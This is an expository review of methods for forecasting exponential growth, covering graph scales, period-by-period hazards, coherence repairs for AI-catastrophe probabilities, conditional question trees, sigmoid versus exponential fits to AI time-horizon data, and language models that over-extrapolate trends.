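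Where logarithmic scales improve forecasts, a well-chosen linear axis sometimes works as well. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, Hutzler and colleagues varied both the scale of the vertical axis and its maximum. For the three fastest outbreaks, people underestimated most when a linear axis ran to 10,000 cases, far above the data. When it ended at 1,000, their forecasts were generally about as good as those from logarithmic graphs.

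Drawing a forecast better may also not change people's opinions. *Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens’ Support* reports that the choice of scale did not affect Canadians' support for confinement, although Romano and colleagues found that it did affect Americans' policy preferences.

Tables spare readers from having to read an axis, but if a table shows only past figures, readers still have to project them forward. Wagenaar and Sagaria's participants did this badly, though less badly than from graphs. A table that includes future figures does the arithmetic for readers, but they then lose the chance to notice that the growth rate is only an assumption. Printing columns for two or three growth rates would keep that assumption visible.

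### Asking for the risk in each period

A researcher who wants a cumulative probability can ask for the hazards and do the compounding. The forecaster gives the chance of the event in the first period, then the chance in the second if it did not happen in the first, and so on. If these answers are h₁, h₂ and so on up to h_T, the cumulative probability is

P = 1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − h_T)

Forecasters can give hazards, meaning the chance that an event happens in each period if it hasn't happened already. Hazards can rise or fall over time, whereas the usual compounding formula assumes a constant risk. They also direct attention to the cases in which nothing has happened yet, which helped participants in McCloy and colleagues' experiments. But those participants knew the risk, while long-range forecasters have to estimate it. No published trial appears to show that giving hazards makes long-range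 forecasters more accurate.

Yearly hazards can be so small that rounding them greatly changes the computed total. If a forecaster believes the yearly hazard is 0.4% but rounds it to 1%, the total over 80 years is 55% instead of 27%. Rounding down to zero makes the total zero. Asking for hazards by decade reduces this problem because the answers are larger and there are fewer of them. Each answer must also assume that the earlier periods passed safely. A forecaster who ignores that condition and repeats today's hazard for every period will overstate the total whenever the hazard is uncertain.

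Asking about several horizons together is easier and makes contradictions visible. But people who see three horizons at once may choose three numbers that look suitably far apart. Their answers would pass a coherence check without reflecting any view of how the risk develops. A survey can guard against this by asking some people about all the horizons and others about only one.

### Repairing an incoherent forecast

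Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance of an AI catastrophe within ten years and 25% within 30, and also says that every decade is equally dangerous. These three statements cannot all be true. The forecaster can resolve the contradiction by giving up any one of them.

| What the forecaster changes | Within 10 years | Within 30 years | Chance in years 11–30 if the first ten are safe |
|---|---|---|---|
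| The long-range figure | 20% | 49% | 36% |
| The short-range figure | 9% | 25% | 17% |
| The belief that every decade is equally dangerous | 20% | 25% | 6% |

The first repair keeps the 80% chance of escaping for a decade and cubes it, which gives 51% for three decades. The second keeps the 75% chance of escaping for 30 years and takes its cube root, which gives 91% for one decade. The third keeps both estimates by letting the yearly hazard fall from 2.2% in the first decade to 0.3% afterwards, and the forecaster should be able to explain the drop.

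All three sets are coherent, yet the 30-year risk is nearly twice as high in the first as in the others. The forecaster has to judge which of the original statements had the best support. If the 20% was a reaction to a month of alarming news and the 25% came from a careful look at comparable dangers, the short-range figure should change. If the forecaster knows the next decade well and chose 25% only because it was a bit more than 20%, the long-range figure should change instead. A compromise, such as 14% and 36%, is also coherent.

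People who teach the compounding formula usually keep the short-range figure and calculate the longer-range figures from it, so if the short-range figure is too high, the others will be too high as well.

### Breaking a distant outcome into nearer questions

McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, tested a way to connect a distant outcome to events that people can observe sooner. Between May 2022 and October 2023, they interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. Each first gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The interviewers then asked for events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would substantially change that probability if they did. An event could depend on an earlier one, so the answers formed a tree.

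From the interviews, the researchers wrote 75 questions precise enough to score. Eight superforecasters then gave the probability of each event and said how they would revise their estimate of extinction if it happened and if it did not. These answers must satisfy a simple rule. If C is the nearer event and U is extinction,

P(U) = P(C) × P(U if C) + P(not C) × P(U if not C)

For example, a forecaster might give a warning event a 30% chance, and extinction a 20% chance if the event happens and 2% if it doesn't. Together these imply a 7.4% chance of extinction. If the forecaster had earlier said 10%, at least one of the four numbers has to change, but the forecaster can't tell which from the rule alone.

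The researchers ranked the questions by value of information, which measures how much a forecaster expects the answer to change their estimate of extinction risk. A question about an almost impossible event scores low, even if the event would change that estimate greatly. The researchers compared 13 of their questions with the ten most popular AI questions from two forecasting platforms, and nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, theirs were nine times as informative on average. Among those resolving between 2050 and 2070, theirs were eleven times as informative, but that difference was not statistically significant.

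The best question was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths by 2050 and the response would be ineffective. It scored 6.3% of the maximum, compared with 0.28% for the best platform question. Knowing whether even the most useful nearer-term event happened would therefore resolve only a little of the uncertainty about extinction.

These scores also depend on people's predictions of how they would change their minds. McCaslin and colleagues plan to check, starting in 2030, whether those predictions were right. They did not test whether the method makes the estimate for 2100 more accurate, and they warn that eight people made these difficult forecasts very quickly. The interviews and question-writing took so much work that they recommend writing only one or two questions per interview.

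A long chain of questions can overcorrect, making the forecast too low. If a catastrophe requires five events and a forecaster gives each a 50% chance, multiplying them yields 3%. But if the events all depend on the same thing, such as how capable AI becomes, the others may be nearly certain once the first has happened, and the right answer could be close to 50%. In a tree, forecasters estimate each probability given the earlier events, which solves the problem only if they imagine that those events have happened. A tree can also leave out routes to the outcome that nobody mentioned in the interviews.

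### Extending the trend, and the case for an S-curve

Trend extrapolation corrects for growth bias by replacing intuition with a calculation. In Farmer and Lafond's method, for example, the forecaster fits a growth rate to past data, projects it forward and adds a range of uncertainty. In the XPT, even the participants' combined forecast was no more accurate than an extrapolation of current trends.

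The main objection is that growth which looks exponential may be the start of an S-curve, or sigmoid. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, made this case with METR's own data. They took the 50% time horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and fitted the curve

horizon = γ × σ(δ₁d + δ₂), where σ(x) = eˣ/(1 + eˣ)

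Here d is the model's release date, γ is the ceiling, and δ₁ and δ₂ set the steepness and timing. Growth is fastest at the inflection point, where the curve reaches half its ceiling. METR had considered a sigmoid and placed the inflection far in the future, but Ge and colleagues found that it had already passed, on 6 June 2025.

The sigmoid fitted the 15 horizons more closely than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair. They chose their curve to minimise this error, while METR fitted the logarithms of the horizons, which gives equal weight to equal percentage errors. With squared errors in minutes, missing a four-minute horizon by half matters less than missing a 160-minute one by 2%, so the newest models largely determine the curve. The sigmoid also has an extra parameter, and nobody had tested either curve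 on data it wasn't fitted to.

Later measurements went well beyond this curve. The curve's ceiling is twice its height at the inflection, and GPT-5 came out two months after the inflection, so the curve implies that no model could ever have twice GPT-5's horizon. On its newer set of tasks, METR put GPT-5 at 214 minutes, Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours (3.4 times GPT-5's figure) and Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more (at least 4.5 times). Estimates of such long horizons are very uncertain. The interval for Opus 4.6 starts at five hours, less than twice GPT-5's figure, so that result alone does not rule out the sigmoid. But METR's 80% horizons, which depend less on scarce long tasks, also rose much more than twofold.

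The exponential forecast was also too low. Mythos Preview appeared about eight months after GPT-5, and a seven-month doubling time would have made its horizon only 2.2 times as long as GPT-5's.

Ge and colleagues' second model is harder to test. It multiplies two sigmoids, one for the underlying language model and one for the later training that teaches it to reason step by step. The first inflects in November 2024 and the second in June 2026. The forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off, so measurements from spring 2026 cannot distinguish the two. In November METR reported that some abilities were still growing exponentially, which counts against a plateau, though METR had added new kinds of tasks by then.

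Forecasters cannot tell an exponential from a sigmoid using early data because the two curves are almost identical far below the sigmoid's ceiling. When eˣ is small, the denominator of σ(x) = eˣ/(1 + eˣ) is nearly 1, so σ(x) is nearly eˣ. When a sigmoid has reached a share s of its ceiling, the exponential it started out on is 1/(1 − s) times as high. The exponential is therefore 1% higher at a hundredth of the ceiling, 11% higher at a tenth, and 100% higher at half. The table compares two curves that start at 16 hours and at first double about every four months, one without a limit and one with a ceiling of 1,000 hours.

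| Time from now | Exponential | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 1 year | 128 hours | 115 hours |
| 2 years | 1,024 hours | 510 hours |
| 3 years | 8,192 hours | 893 hours |

After a year the curves differ by about 10%, far less than the uncertainty in METR's estimate for a single model. After three years they differ ninefold.

Ge and colleagues consider continued exponential growth plausible and do not claim to have shown that progress will stop. In their view, a long exponential can be a series of S-curves, each from a new technique that takes over as the last one levels off. Extending the trend then assumes that breakthroughs as large as step-by-step reasoning will keep arriving, and fitting a curve to past horizons cannot show whether they will.

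### Language models that follow a trend too far

Trusting a trend too much is the opposite error to growth bias. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) tested 29 language models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.6, on quantities that grow faster than a straight line and may suddenly reverse. They found that the models made this error, and that the error was worse in the more capable ones.

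Each model forecast each quantity by giving five percentiles, from the 10th to the 90th. Merrill and colleagues scored the whole distribution with the continuous ranked probability score, which penalises probability placed far from the outcome. They correlated each model's accuracy with its rank on Epoch AI's index of general capability. A positive correlation means more capable models forecast better.

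| Series | Correlation between capability and accuracy |
|---|---|
| Strategy game, longest horizon | −0.42 |
| Simulated epidemics that peak and decline | −0.62 |
| Straight-line growth followed by a similar drop | +0.61 |
| COVID-19 cases in 60 countries | −0.54 |
| US house prices after 2005, three years ahead | −0.67 |
| Hyperinflation, one to four years ahead | −0.59 |
| US measles, 1928–1962, 20 weeks ahead | −0.41 |
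| Recent US influenza | +0.14, not significant |

At short range, more capable models did better, with correlations of +0.67 in the game and +0.64 for measles two weeks ahead. This relationship reverses only when a crash follows accelerating growth, since a crash in the straight-line series did not reverse it.

Most of the error came from the top of the distribution. More capable models detected the growth and raised their 90th percentile to match, but left their 10th percentile almost unchanged. When the growth trend broke, those upper estimates were far too high. A model that missed the acceleration, much as a person with growth bias would, made a smaller error.

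A straight-line forecast can have a smaller average error than a compounding one when growth might not last. In a simple example, a quantity starts at 100 and will either double five times, to 3,200, or end up back at 100. One forecaster compounds and predicts 3,200, while another adds 100 five times and predicts 600. If growth continues, the first is exactly right and the second is off by 2,600. If the quantity falls back to 100, the first is off by 3,100 and the second by 500. The straight-line forecaster therefore has the smaller average error whenever the quantity is more likely than not to fall back.

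Merrill and colleagues chose the COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation series because their growth trends had already broken, so those results don't show how often models would fail in ordinary use. The measles data are better evidence because they cover 1,339 outbreaks by state and season, both severe and mild. The high upper percentiles helped in severe seasons, but routine seasons were more common. The models also differ in many ways besides capability. To separate two of these, the researchers compared four versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 and found that larger size and the training that turns a raw model into an assistant each increased the error.

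The choice of score can hide the problem. On yes-or-no questions about the same game, such as whether a treasury would grow, more capable models did better, with a correlation of +0.45. On such a question, forecasts of 3,200 and 600 are equally right or wrong if both fall on the same side of the threshold.

Telling the models that the trend "may or may not continue" did not help with COVID-19 or hyperinflation and helped only partly with house prices. Naming the subject changed the correlation for COVID-19 from −0.49 to +0.39 but changed nothing for hyperinflation, although models identified the crisis in answer to 46 of 48 direct questions. When Claude Opus 4.6 forecast Brazilian prices from the late 1980s, its output included the possibility that a currency reform could end the inflation, but it still followed the trend, and its median forecast was about seven million times too high.
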